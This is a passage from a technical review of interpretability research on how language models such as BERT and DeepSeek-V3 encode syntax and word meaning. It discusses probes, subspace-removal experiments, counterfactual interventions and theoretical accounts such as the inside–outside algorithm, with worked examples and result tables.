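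The probe could also select different dimensions on another run, because its loss isn't convex when the rotation is shared. The standard structural probe's loss is convex when B is square. Limisiewicz and Mareček conclude only that BERT encodes these two particular structures separately. They don't claim that syntactic and lexical information are unrelated, and they say that other annotations might well reveal an overlap.

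### Neurons, rotations and general linear maps

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, compared three ways of dividing a vector into a syntactic part and a semantic part. In each case they multiplied the vector h by a square matrix Q and cut the result into three blocks:

Qh = (z_syntax, z_meaning, z_rest)

The three versions constrain Q differently. In one, Q can only reorder the entries of h, which tests whether individual neurons specialise. In another, Q can rotate the space, which tests for perpendicular subspaces. In the third, Q can be any invertible linear map, within a limit on how unevenly it stretches the space.

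Saha and colleagues trained Q on 3,900 sentences, each with a paraphrase and a sentence of the same structure but different content, which they had another language model write. Training pulled each sentence towards its paraphrase in the meaning block and towards its structural match in the syntax block. They took the vectors from the second-to-last layer of three left-to-right models and averaged them over each sentence's tokens.

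They tested the blocks on 627 new sentences. In the syntactic test, they mixed one structural match with 70 paraphrases and checked whether the match was the sentence's nearest neighbour. If the syntax block succeeds with frequency p and the meaning block with frequency q, the syntactic selectivity is (p − q)/p. A value of 0 means the syntax block has no advantage, and 0.94 means the meaning block succeeds only 6% as often. The semantic test is the reverse, with one paraphrase among 70 structural matches.

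| Model | Selectivity | Reordered neurons | Rotation | General linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | Syntactic | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| | Semantic | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Pythia, 410 million | Syntactic | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| | Semantic | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | Syntactic | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| | Semantic | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.79 |

(The paper's main text attributes the figures for the 410-million-parameter Pythia to GPT-2 XL, but the table's caption and the appendix agree on Pythia.)

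Individual neurons barely separate syntax from meaning, and in GPT-2 XL they don't do so at all. A rotation achieves most of the syntactic selectivity that a general linear map does, and in the larger Pythia it does just as well on meaning. The rotation result is the relevant one for the 2019 conjecture, because a general linear map doesn't preserve angles. Suppose a model encodes syntax along (1, 0) and meaning along (1, 1), which are 45° apart. The map (x, y) → (x − y, y) sends them to (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular. A linear map can do the same for any two subspaces that have no direction in common, which includes nearly all pairs of small random ones. Only the limit on stretching can prevent this, and in a check on an image model some of the fitted maps stretched the space about 10,000 times as much in one direction as in another.

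The blocks can't overlap after the transformation, because the method assigns separate coordinates to each. Saha and colleagues found that the blocks remain selective on new sentences. However, the syntactic test makes high selectivity fairly easy to reach. The meaning block was trained to place paraphrases close together, and the test mixes the correct answer with 70 paraphrases, so the meaning block is almost bound to fail. Selectivity is also a ratio, so it doesn't show how often the syntax block succeeds. Success rates of 80% and 5% give the same selectivity as 8% and 0.5%.

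The syntax block may also rely on cues simpler than syntax, such as function words. For the published example "Whales breathe through blowholes on their heads when surfacing", the structural matches include a sentence about dolphins that navigate "through echoes in their brains when hunting". The content words differ, but "through", "their" and "when" stay in the same places. A block that registered only such function words could find many of the matches. Paraphrases also often share content words, as Saha and colleagues acknowledge. A baseline with context-free word vectors would show how much of the result these cues could explain, but the language experiment doesn't include one.

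Saha and colleagues did run controls on other kinds of network. When they shuffled the labels for an image model, selectivity fell to about chance. They also tried to separate the content of a picture from its category, which should be impossible because the content determines the category, and the method failed as expected. These checks make it less likely that a flexible map can create a separation that the network doesn't have, but none of them used a language model. The language results also rely entirely on retrieving similar sentences, and Saha and colleagues name tests of behaviour as the next step.

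### Sentence vectors in a much larger model

Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, studied DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. They looked for the two kinds of information by averaging vectors rather than training a probe. They represented a sentence's syntax by the average vector of other sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech, and its meaning by the average vector of its translations into six languages. Averaging should cancel whatever the sentences don't have in common.

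They then measured how much of the original vector's squared length lies along each average. The syntactic share was larger in the early layers, and the semantic share was larger in the central ones. Together the two averages accounted for at most about 40% of the squared length in the central layers. Some of the remainder probably encodes grammar and meaning that a single average direction can't capture.

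Acevedo and colleagues also found that sentences with the same structure looked more alike when they concatenated the vectors of each sentence's last few tokens than when they averaged them, presumably because averaging discards much of the word order. Paraphrases looked more alike with averaging. Saha and colleagues derived their syntax block from averaged vectors, which is another reason to suspect that it depends partly on function words.

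The separation in DeepSeek-V3 also seems lopsided. Removing the semantic direction barely changed how similar the vectors were for sentences with the same structure, but removing the syntactic direction made the vectors for paraphrases noticeably less similar.

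## What happens when a subspace is removed or altered

To find out what information in a vector the rest of the network uses, researchers alter the vectors partway through the network, run the remaining layers, and see whether the predictions change. Overlap measures and retrieval tests can't show this because they only measure what researchers can read from a vector.

The most useful evidence that syntax and word meaning occupy separate subspaces is a double dissociation, in which removing the syntactic subspace harms only performance on syntactic tasks and removing the semantic subspace harms only performance on semantic tasks. One of these results alone isn't enough. If removing the syntactic subspace harmed only syntactic performance, that performance might simply be easier to disrupt. But this couldn't also explain why removing the semantic subspace harmed only semantic performance.

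The direct test of the 2019 conjecture would be to remove the structural probe's directions from BERT and check whether word senses can still be distinguished, then remove the semantic probe's directions and check whether the parse can still be recovered. None of the studies below did exactly that, though several did something related.

### A removal in numbers

Suppose the unit vector w = (0.6, 0.8, 0) separates singular nouns from plural ones, and take two invented vectors:

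dog = (2, 1, 5), dogs = (−0.4, −2.2, 5)

Their dot products with w are 2 and −2. Projection removal subtracts from each vector h its component along w:

h′ = h − (h·w)w

For "dog" this gives (2, 1, 5) − 2(0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.8, −0.6, 5). For "dogs" it gives (−0.4, −2.2, 5) + 2(0.6, 0.8, 0), which is also (0.8, −0.6, 5). The vectors are now identical, so no later layer can distinguish them. Subtracting twice as much from "dog" gives (−0.4, −2.2, 5), the original vector for "dogs", so the same direction can be used to flip a property as well as erase it. Removing a whole subspace means repeating the subtraction for each of a set of perpendicular unit vectors that span it.

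Removing w also removes any other information that lies along it. The first entry of "dog" fell from 2 to 0.8, which would matter if that entry also helped to encode meaning. The third entry didn't change because its axis is at right angles to w. If syntax and meaning were orthogonal in BERT, removing one would leave the other intact.

### Three dimensions for verbs, four for nouns

In *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, Hernandez and Andreas (2021) first looked for the smallest subspace that contains a given linguistic variable. For each number of dimensions d, they trained a linear map into d dimensions together with a small non-linear network that predicted the variable from the mapped vectors. They tried every d from 1 to 32, then 64, 128 and so on, and reported the smallest d whose accuracy was within 5 percentage points of the best. They also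 ran a control task in which each vocabulary word had a random tag.

| BERT-base layer | Part of speech | Type of link | Which word is the head | Random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84%, 5 dimensions | 88%, 6 | 71%, 17 | 80%, 128 |
| 4 | 88%, 6 | 90%, 5 | 77%, 13 | 80%, 128 |
| 8 | 88%, 7 | 90%, 5 | 81%, 13 | 75%, 256 |
| 12 | 85%, 10 | 88%, 6 | 76%, 20 | 68%, 256 |

Predicting real parts of speech takes far fewer dimensions than predicting random tags, so the small numbers aren't just a general property of BERT's vectors. The control task for heads was an exception, needing only 9 to 12 dimensions, and Hernandez and Andreas suspect that it was too easy. The 13 dimensions for heads aren't comparable to the structural probe's 64 or more, because a non-linear network can divide a few dimensions into many regions and doesn't have to fit the distances between all the words in a sentence.

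Hernandez and Andreas then searched for smaller subspaces inside the one for parts of speech. In many layers, they found one about half its size that separates the different kinds of verb, and a similar one for nouns. BERT's starting vectors and layers 1 and 4 had no such small subspace for nouns. Some nesting is expected, since a space that separates all the tags must also separate the verb tags, and separating fewer tags should take fewer dimensions. None of these subspaces corresponds to a handful of neurons. When Hernandez and Andreas could only keep or drop individual entries of the vector, they had to keep more than half.

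The researchers intervened on BERT's final layer, using sentences such as "The author that the senators hurt is okay", in which a second noun comes between the subject and its verb. They blanked out either the subject or the main verb, then removed either the 3-dimensional verb subspace or the 4-dimensional noun subspace from the vector at the blank. Removing the verb subspace weakened BERT's preference for the correct verb form but hardly changed its choice between "author" and "authors". Removing the noun subspace weakened its preference for the correct noun form but hardly changed its choice of verb.

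Removing less than 1% of the dimensions produced this double dissociation. The removal made BERT's predictions of the verb's form less certain but barely changed the total probability it gave to verbs of any kind in that position, which fell from 0.54 to 0.50. The test was small, with three sets of 13 sentences, each in four versions.

However, both halves of this dissociation concern grammar. The final layer also feeds directly into BERT's output step, so the experiment shows which directions that step uses to choose a word form, but little about how earlier layers work out which noun is the subject. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues studied those earlier layers in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022). They too found that BERT uses separate subspaces for the number of nouns and the number of verbs, and that removing the verb encoding at the noun's position did no harm. Number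 information passes from the noun to the verb between layers 3 and 8, mostly through other words in the sentence.

### Removing everything a linear probe can find

BERT may store a property in several places, of which a small subspace is only one. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) therefore tried to remove every linear trace of the property. They trained a linear classifier for it, removed the directions the classifier used, trained a new classifier on what was left, and repeated this until the classifier did about as well as always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how often BERT still predicted the right word for a blank. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

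These are the results for the final layer. Before any removal, BERT was right 57.0% of the time on the data for the first three properties and 57.7% on the data for the others.

| Property removed | Directions removed | Words predicted correctly (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of link to the head | 820 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 675 | 6.0 | 24.7 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 240 | 33.3 | 54.6 |
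| Named entity | 95 | 48.4 | 56.9 |
| Start of a phrase | 35 | 56.9 | 57.5 |
| End of a phrase | 52 | 56.2 | 57.3 |

The first row is uninformative because BERT-base has only 768 dimensions. Removing 820 directions, some of them redundant, destroys practically everything, and so does the random control. The third row is much clearer, since targeted and random removal differ by 21 points. Accuracy fell most on function words, from 78% to 4% on conjunctions and from 82% to 17% on determiners. In one sentence, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate". Accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%.

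A linear probe could identify the start of a phrase 86% of the time and the end 83% of the time, but removing this information reduced BERT's accuracy only slightly more than removing random directions did. When the word was visible in the input instead of blank, removing the information slightly raised accuracy. In that setting, how well a probe could read each of the six properties was almost uncorrelated with how much BERT's predictions depended on it.

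BERT may still use phrase structure in its middle layers without depending on it at the end. When Elazar and colleagues removed phrase boundaries from earlier layers, the harm was greatest at layers 5 to 7, close to where the structural probe works best. Interventions at earlier layers are harder to interpret, though, because later layers can rebuild what is missing. When the words were visible, removing the 12 part-of-speech tags from any of the first seven layers lowered a probe's accuracy on later layers by only 6 to 13 points.

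### Gentler removals

The size of these removals was a serious problem. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three of the properties. For two of them, removing random directions now did more damage than removing the targeted ones, which leaves no evidence that BERT used either property.

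They then tried two methods that remove at most one direction per label. Mean projection removes the direction of the difference between the average vector of the words with a label and the average of the rest. LEACE, which is more elaborate, provably removes all linear information about the labels. The figures in brackets are for removing the same number of random directions, and BERT again started at 57.0%.

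| Property removed | Repeated removal (%) | Mean projection (%) | LEACE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of link to the head | 17.0 (9.2) | 44.6 (56.7) | 48.2 (56.5) |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 13.9 (4.7) | 34.2 (56.7) | 37.6 (56.6) |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 33.3 (54.3) | 48.6 (56.9) | 50.4 (56.7) |

Removing 41 well-chosen directions for the type of link causes a drop of 9 to 12 points, while removing 41 random ones causes a drop of less than one. This modest drop is better evidence than the original fall to 4.7% that BERT uses the information.

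Both studies also gave the correct labels back and retrained the output step, to check that the removal had not destroyed other important information. With the gentler methods, accuracy rose to between 64% and 67%, higher than before the removal. That makes the check less convincing, because a hidden word's true part of speech is a strong hint about the word, so accuracy could recover even if the removal had destroyed something else.

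Removal may also be an unreliable intervention in itself. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) used separately trained probes to measure how fully an intervention changes its target property (completeness) and how little it changes another property (selectivity). The target was the subject's grammatical number, and the other property was the number of a different noun just before the verb. In BERT's final layer, repeated removal scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity. A method that used the same classifiers to push the vector to the opposite grammatical number scored 1.00 and 0.72.

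Canby and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because an erased vector is unlike anything BERT or the probes were trained on. Swapping "boy" for "boys" gives an ordinary sentence, but English has no nouns without number. They also found that no method was reliable at every layer.

### Turning singular into plural

Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, flipped the number of the subject instead of erasing it. They found perpendicular unit vectors b₁, …, b_k that separate singular from plural subjects, and replaced each vector h with

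h − α Σⱼ (h·bⱼ)bⱼ

Setting α = 1 removes the subspace, and setting α = 2 gives the reflection that turned "dog" into "dogs" above. The effect was strongest with k = 8 and α = 5, which moves the vector to the opposite side, four times as far out as it started.

The test sentences had a clause between subject and verb, as in "The author that the teachers admire is happy", with the main verb blank. BERT-base chose correctly between "is" and "are" 91.7% of the time. When Hao and Linzen flipped the grammatical number encoded in the vectors of all the words at layer 8, accuracy fell to 15.4%. Erasing the number should have left BERT guessing, with about 50% accuracy, so the much lower result means it was following the altered number. Changing only the subject's vector at layer 8 reduced accuracy to 57.5%, because by then the information had spread to other words. A flip at layer 12, using directions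 fitted at the verb's position, reduced accuracy to 7.6%.

Flipping the same eight dimensions did not make BERT any worse at predicting words other than nouns and verbs, whereas flipping eight random dimensions multiplied its perplexity on those words by about 53. Higher perplexity means worse predictions.

This is the strongest evidence that BERT uses a linear encoding of a grammatical property, but it concerns number, a single two-way feature, rather than a whole parse. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) tested something closer to structure by altering what the blank verb's vector encodes about relative clauses. If BERT wrongly treated the verb in the example as part of the clause "that the teachers admire", it should make the verb agree with "teachers". According to a review, *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024),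 the results suggest that BERT uses clause boundaries to decide which noun the verb agrees with. The effects were weaker, however, and Hao and Linzen put the largest at no more than 35 percentage points.

### Moving vectors towards another parse

Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, altered the parse itself, using sentences with two possible structures. In "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling", the blank could be "were", if the boy and the dog were both falling, or "was", if "the dog" begins a new clause. The method has three steps:

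1. Run the sentence through BERT-large up to a chosen layer.
2. Keep a trained syntactic probe fixed and adjust the word vectors by gradient descent until the probe's output fits one of the two parses.
3. Pass the adjusted vectors, called counterfactual embeddings, through the remaining layers and compare the probabilities of "was", "were" and similar words.

With distance probes, BERT's predictions shifted to fit the chosen parse, and a non-linear probe with three layers gave the best results. At BERT's layers 4 to 21, the parse with a joint subject made plural verbs more likely than the other parse did. The predictions also shifted to match the parse in a second test, which didn't involve grammatical number. In "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran", one parse calls for a word like "she" and the other for an adverb like "immediately".

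The linear distance probe had a weaker effect, and the depth probe had no consistent effect, although it recovers the syntax tree well. No probe consistently changed the answers of a BERT model further trained to answer questions. Tucker and colleagues took this as a sign, though not proof, that this model didn't use the syntax the probes had found.

Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) challenged that interpretation in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, arguing that BERT might store the same syntactic information more than once. If the model uses one copy and the probe uses another, changing the probe's copy won't affect the model's output. To check for copies, they estimated how much information BERT-base's layer 4 vectors hold about a word's depth in the parse tree. The first 384 entries held 2.2 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits) and the other 384 held 2.6.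 If the two halves held separate information, the whole vector should have held about 4.8 nats, but it held only 2.7.

They therefore switched off random entries in the vectors while training the probes, so that no probe could depend on a single copy of the information. With these probes, changing the depths also shifted BERT's predictions for blanks, and changing the parse changed the question-answering model's answers. Moving that model's vectors towards the correct parse improved its answers to tricky questions, such as what was green after "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green".

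Two models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another still showed no effect. But both answered "yes" to every ambiguous test item from the start, so syntax had little chance to change their answers. Supplying the correct parse also made no significant difference in a further test, where one of the models was already 99% accurate.

Gradient descent through a non-linear probe can also change more than the parse. In Canby and colleagues' tests on grammatical number, interventions of this type had a selectivity of only about 0.4 in the final layer, though it was higher in earlier layers. But the shifts in Tucker and colleagues' experiments went in the direction that each parse predicts, which random damage wouldn't explain.

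This redundancy also matters for the 2019 conjecture. If BERT stores syntax in several places, the 64 or so directions that a structural probe finds make up only one of several syntactic subspaces. Removing them might leave BERT's grammar largely intact, and even if they are orthogonal to meaning, the other subspaces might not be.

### Removing grammar and meaning from DeepSeek-V3

Acevedo and colleagues compared grammar with meaning in DeepSeek-V3, which none of these experiments did. They used the two averages described earlier, one over sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech and one over a sentence's translations into six languages. Other language models wrote the 2,098 sentences, which follow 96 part-of-speech patterns. For instance, "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" has the same pattern as "A clever fox hid behind a bush".

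To remove grammar from a sentence vector X, they subtracted its component along the average S for its pattern:

X − (X·S / ‖S‖²) S

This is the projection removal described above, with S/‖S‖ as the unit vector w. The procedure for removing meaning is the same, but uses T, the average of the translations, in place of S. Neither average includes the sentence itself. Each removal takes out a single direction, but that direction varies with the pattern or sentence, so the procedure does not remove one fixed subspace.

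They then tried to read grammar and meaning from the altered vectors. For grammar, a linear classifier had to name the sentence's pattern out of the 96. For meaning, they checked whether the sentence's English paraphrase was among the three most similar paraphrases by cosine. Each figure is for the best layer:

| Removed from the vector | Pattern identified | Paraphrase in top three |
|---|---|---|
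| Nothing | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Meaning | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Grammar | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Meaning of a random sentence | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Grammar of a random pattern | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Removing meaning hurts only the search for paraphrases, and removing grammar hurts only the classifier, which is a double dissociation on these two tests. Finding the paraphrase becomes slightly easier without grammar, presumably because a sentence and its paraphrase differ in structure. Two smaller models showed the same pattern. In Qwen2-7B, removing grammar lowered the classifier's score from 0.82 to 0.01, and removing meaning lowered the paraphrase score from 0.91 to 0.66. In Gemma-3-12B, the classifier's score fell from 0.86 to 0.01 and the paraphrase score from 0.55 to 0.42.

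The collapse in the classifier's accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the choice of which direction to remove depends on the right answer. Suppose the averages for two patterns are A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), and the classifier picks the pattern with the larger dot product. A sentence with pattern A and vector (3, 2) scores 3 for A and 2 for B, so the classifier is right. Removing A's direction leaves (0, 2), which scores 0 for A and 2 for B, so the classifier is wrong. Removing B's direction instead, as the random control might, leaves (3, 0) and widens the right answer's lead.

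Acevedo and colleagues trained the classifier on unaltered vectors from the same set of sentences they used to compute the averages. The fall to 0.10 therefore shows that the classifier depended on the direction they removed. It doesn't show that the altered vectors contain no other trace of the pattern. Testing that would require training a new classifier on them.

Sentences with the same part-of-speech pattern can also differ in syntactic structure. In "I ate the mango with a spoon", one of Acevedo and colleagues' examples, the final phrase belongs with the verb. They pair it with a sentence about liking a plot's twist, which has the same pattern, but there the final phrase belongs with the noun before it. In the samples they checked, most patterns usually went with one structure. All the sentences had six to ten words, so the experiments did not test the long and deeply nested trees that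 give structural probes the most trouble. The two averages together cover at most about 40% of a vector's squared length in the central layers, so the removals left most of each vector unchanged.

More importantly, Acevedo and colleagues did not test how the removals affect the text that the model generates. Their results concern what can be read from the altered vectors, as with a probe. The BERT experiments are smaller but come closer to showing what information a model uses.

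### Why two measures of meaning disagree

Acevedo and colleagues' other measure gives a different picture. It compares neighbourhoods: for each sentence, they found the nearest other sentence, then checked how near the paraphrases of those two sentences were to each other. They also did this in reverse. If there are N sentences and the average ranks in the two directions are r₁ and r₂, the similarity is

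1 − (r₁ + r₂)/N

With 2,000 sentences and an average rank of 200 both ways, this is 0.8. Unrelated sets of vectors score about 0.

With this measure, as the previous section noted, removing grammar made paraphrases less similar, especially in the central layers. Removing meaning affected grammatical similarity only about as much as removing a random sentence's meaning did, so the result is a single dissociation rather than a double one. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that removing grammar may also remove information that matters for meaning, such as where a noun stands in relation to the verb.

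That explanation alone leaves it unclear why the paraphrase search improved. The two tests may depend on different parts of meaning, with the paraphrase search relying on what distinguishes a sentence from the others and neighbourhoods relying more on what sentences have in common. One of the patterns includes "We can barely see the stars", "You could neatly arrange the items" and "We should fairly distribute the tasks". These sentences share a structure, but each also describes what someone can or should do, and their average probably contains some of that shared meaning. Removing that average would disturb the neighbourhoods without making any one sentence harder to match with its paraphrase.

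Consistent with this account, Acevedo and colleagues found a mean cosine of only about 0.1 between a sentence's grammar average and its meaning average, after subtracting the overall average vector. At that angle, removing one direction takes away about 1% of the other's squared length (0.1² = 0.01). The drop in paraphrase similarity therefore more likely comes from meaning that the average over translations misses than from overlap between the two averages. Testing sentences that share a grammatical pattern but no common theme would help separate grammar from this shared meaning.

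## Why training might produce these geometries

The theorem about Pythagorean embeddings does not establish whether training would lead a network to that arrangement. An explanation has to show why learning to guess missing words better would lead a network to store parses or word senses at all, and why it would store them in this form.

### Parsing as a way to fill in blanks

For syntax, Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023), in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, worked out the first part for an artificial language. They assumed that a probabilistic context-free grammar generates the text. Such a grammar is a list of rules, each with a probability, that replace a label with two other labels or with a word. Here is an invented one:

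| Label | Becomes |
|---|---|
| Sentence | Noun + Verb phrase (1) |
| Verb phrase | Verb A + Noun (0.6), Verb B + Adverb (0.4) |
| Noun | dogs (0.5), cats (0.5) |
| Verb A | eat (0.5), chase (0.5) |
| Verb B | eat (0.25), bark (0.75) |
| Adverb | often (0.5), noisily (0.5) |

The inside–outside algorithm, which dates from the 1970s, computes two numbers for each label and each stretch of words. The inside probability α is the chance that the label produces exactly those words. For a verb phrase and "eat cats", it is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15. The outside probability β is the chance that the grammar produces the rest of the sentence with that label in the gap. In "dogs eat cats", the rest is "dogs", so β is 0.5. The product αβ, here 0.075, is the probability of getting this sentence with a verb phrase covering "eat cats". If a stretch of words can be split in several ways, the algorithm adds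 up their probabilities.

The outside probabilities also solve BERT's training task. In "dogs eat ___", the blank could be a noun or an adverb:

β(Noun) = 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15

β(Adverb) = 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.05

The blank is therefore a noun with probability 0.15/0.20, or 75%, so "dogs" and "cats" get 37.5% each and the two adverbs get 12.5% each. After "chase", the adverbs would have zero probability.

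The inside–outside algorithm gives the exact probabilities for a blank given the visible words, so no predictor can have a lower average loss. Zhao and colleagues proved this for any probabilistic context-free grammar, and extended it to several blanks by treating the blank symbol as an extra word. A network that predicts perfectly on text generated by such a grammar must therefore output the same probabilities as the algorithm, though it could compute them differently.

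### Fitting the algorithm into attention layers

Attention suits this calculation well. Suppose the vector for each word stores the inside probabilities of all the stretches that begin or end there. To find α for the stretch from word i to word j, the network adds up the ways to combine a left part that begins at i with a right part that ends at j, weighted by the probabilities of the rules. That sum has the form hᵢᵀAhⱼ, as does the dot product of a query and a key. In the construction by Zhao and colleagues, the first layer handles stretches of two words, the second handles stretches of three, and so on. The later layers compute the outside probabilities, from the longest stretches down to single words.

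The exact version needs one attention head for every label, and the grammar they used for the Penn Treebank has 1,600. They also designed an approximate version that keeps the 20 most frequent phrase labels and compresses them into 15 combinations. For a sentence of 25 words, the sizes are:

| | Layers | Heads per layer | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact construction | 49 | 1,600 | 80,001 |
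| Approximate construction | 51 | 15 | 1,275 |
| BERT-base | 12 | 12 | 768 |
| BERT-large | 24 | 16 | 1,024 |

The approximation lowers the F1 score for recovering phrases from 78.8 to 71.3 and raises perplexity on blanks from 50.8 to 55.5. With that modest loss, the number of heads becomes realistic and the width nearly so. The number of layers doesn't, and Zhao and colleagues say they don't know how to reduce it. (Their attention also replaces the softmax with a function that sets negative matches to zero, so BERT could not run the construction as it stands.)

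### What the trained models contain

A construction shows only what a network could do, so to see what training does, Zhao and colleagues trained several versions of RoBERTa on 10 million sentences generated from their English grammar. The grammar chooses each word only by its label, so "dogs bark" is no more likely than "dogs evaporate". This removes the bias toward plausible word combinations from both the training text and the test, whereas the Jabberwocky experiment could remove it only from the test.

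They then fitted linear probes for phrase structure. On new sentences from the grammar, the inside–outside algorithm itself scored 81.6.

| Layers in the model | Best probe score (F1) | Perplexity on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.2 | 110.6 |
| 3 | 70.0 | 105.8 |
| 6 | 71.2 | 104.6 |
| 12 | 71.3 | 106.7 |

The models' starting vectors scored below 41, so training a model to fill in blanks makes phrase structure readable, even when meaning can't help. This is the best evidence for the theory. But a three-layer model does almost as well as a twelve-layer one, although the construction needs another layer for each extra word in a phrase. The trained models must be using some shortcut. The single-layer model's perplexity is also only about 4% worse than the twelve-layer model's, so parsing well seems to improve prediction only slightly on this text.

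The shortcut may rely partly on adjacent words. When Zhao and colleagues gave a small network the starting vectors of a word and its two neighbours, it scored 62.7 without attention. This fits Kunz and Kuhlmann's suspicion that probes can do well using the identities of nearby words.

A second set of probes tried to recover the probabilities the algorithm assigns to whether a stretch of words forms a phrase. A small network's predictions had a correlation of 0.93 with the true values for stretches of two words, and 0.77 for ten words. On a control task with random targets, the same kind of network reached 0.66 for two words and 0.68 for ten. The result for short phrases is therefore solid, but for long ones most of the correlation could come from memorisation. Zhao and colleagues accept that their models may work quite differently from the algorithm and merely happen to contain these probabilities.

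Even if BERT did compute these probabilities, the theory would explain why its vectors contain syntactic information but not why the tree geometry is a Pythagorean embedding. In the construction, each word's vector stores the probabilities in separate slots, and nothing places linked words close together or makes the squared distance between two words equal the number of links between them.

### An ambiguous word as a weighted sum

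The corresponding work on meaning began with older systems that give each word a single vector. Coenen and colleagues called such a vector a kind of average meaning, and Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, had already shown that this is close to literally true. If a word has two senses that occur f₁ and f₂ times in the training text, its vector is approximately

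v = f₁/(f₁ + f₂) · v₁ + f₂/(f₁ + f₂) · v₂

where v₁ and v₂ are the vectors the senses would have received if they had been spelled differently. Suppose "bark" occurs 300 times in the tree sense and 100 times in the dog sense, and the sense vectors are (4, 0) and (0, 4). The vector for "bark" is then ¾(4, 0) + ¼(0, 4) = (3, 1). Its cosine is 0.95 with the tree sense and 0.32 with the dog sense.

Arora and colleagues assumed that every short passage has a topic, represented by a vector c, and that word w appears in it with a probability proportional to exp(c·v_w), where v_w is the word's vector. From this they derived that a word's vector is roughly a fixed linear map of the average vector of the words around it. Some passages containing "bark" are about trees and others are about dogs, so the average over all of them is a weighted average of the two groups' averages. A linear map preserves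 weighted averages, so the vector for "bark" is roughly the same weighted average of the vectors its two senses would have if they were separate words.

To test this prediction, they merged random pairs of words into artificial ambiguous words and retrained the vectors. With ten pairs, the new vectors had an average cosine of about 0.9 with the predicted ones. With 30,000 pairs, which replaced about 90% of the vocabulary, the average was still above 0.7. They had no hand-labelled corpus for real words, so they built a vector for each sense from its WordNet definition and examples. The word's own vector had a cosine of 0.72 to 0.76 with the subspace spanned by its senses. A random vector in 300 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.1 with the span of three others, but that is a low bar because a word's definitions are bound to resemble its typical contexts. The test also doesn't check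 the weights given to each sense.

A vector can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways, so the formula alone doesn't identify the senses. Arora and colleagues searched for about 2,000 directions, shared by the whole vocabulary, such that each word's vector is a sum of at most five of them. For "spring", they found directions for months, car suspension, flowers, creeks and weather.

BERT's starting vector for "bark" is also the same in every sentence, so it may well be a similar mixture. But BERT trains that vector together with all the layers above it, and the theorem doesn't cover joint training. The formula also suggests how much BERT must rely on context to distinguish senses. In Loureiro and colleagues' data, the container sense of "pitcher" would make up only 0.3% of the weighted sum, yet BERT-large separated it perfectly from the baseball player sense.

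### Groups from a table of words and contexts

Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors, which is the usual explanation for clusters of related words. *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) derives a precise version of this explanation for models trained to predict the next word. It starts from a table with a row for each word and a column for each context. An entry is 1 if the word ever follows that context in the training text and 0 otherwise. The paper then subtracts each column's average from its entries.

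Take four words and six contexts of the form "The organism that … is". Dogs and eagles both follow "moves around", oaks and tulips both follow "grows roots", and each word also has one context of its own, such as "barks". A singular value decomposition breaks the adjusted table into patterns, each with a score for every word and a singular value for its strength:

| Pattern | dog | eagle | oak | tulip | Strength |
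|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal or plant | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.73 |
| Dog or eagle | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Oak or tulip | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 1 |

According to the theory, each entry of a word's vector is the word's score multiplied by the square root of the strength, up to an overall scale and a rotation. This puts "dog" at a distance of 1.41 from "eagle" and 1.65 from "oak", so the animals and plants form separate groups even though no word was labelled as an animal or a plant.

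The theory also predicts that the model learns stronger patterns first. A pattern of strength σ appears after a time proportional to 1/σ, so the model should learn to tell animals from plants before it can tell dogs from eagles. A two-layer transformer trained on sentences of this kind learned in that order. However, the proof uses squared error instead of the usual training loss.

The other assumptions are hard to meet. The model must be able to choose any vector for any context, whatever its architecture, and the vectors need at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words. BERT's vectors have far fewer. Zhao and Thrampoulidis also looked at GPT-2, where combinations of several directions picked out recognisable groups of words. But factorising the table for GPT-2's training text would have taken too much computation, so they took the directions from GPT-2's own vectors. The result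 shows that those vectors have interpretable groups, but it doesn't show whether the groups come from the table.

In their smaller experiments, the same procedure found patterns for months and numbers, but also for past-tense verbs and prepositions. Individual directions rarely had a clear meaning. The patterns are perpendicular by construction, but the theory does not divide them into a syntactic set and a semantic set, which the 2019 conjecture would require.

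### Circles and hierarchies

Two papers from 2026 predict more specific shapes. Both use the fact that models like word2vec learn vectors whose dot products approximate a measure of how often two words occur near each other:

M(i, j) = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

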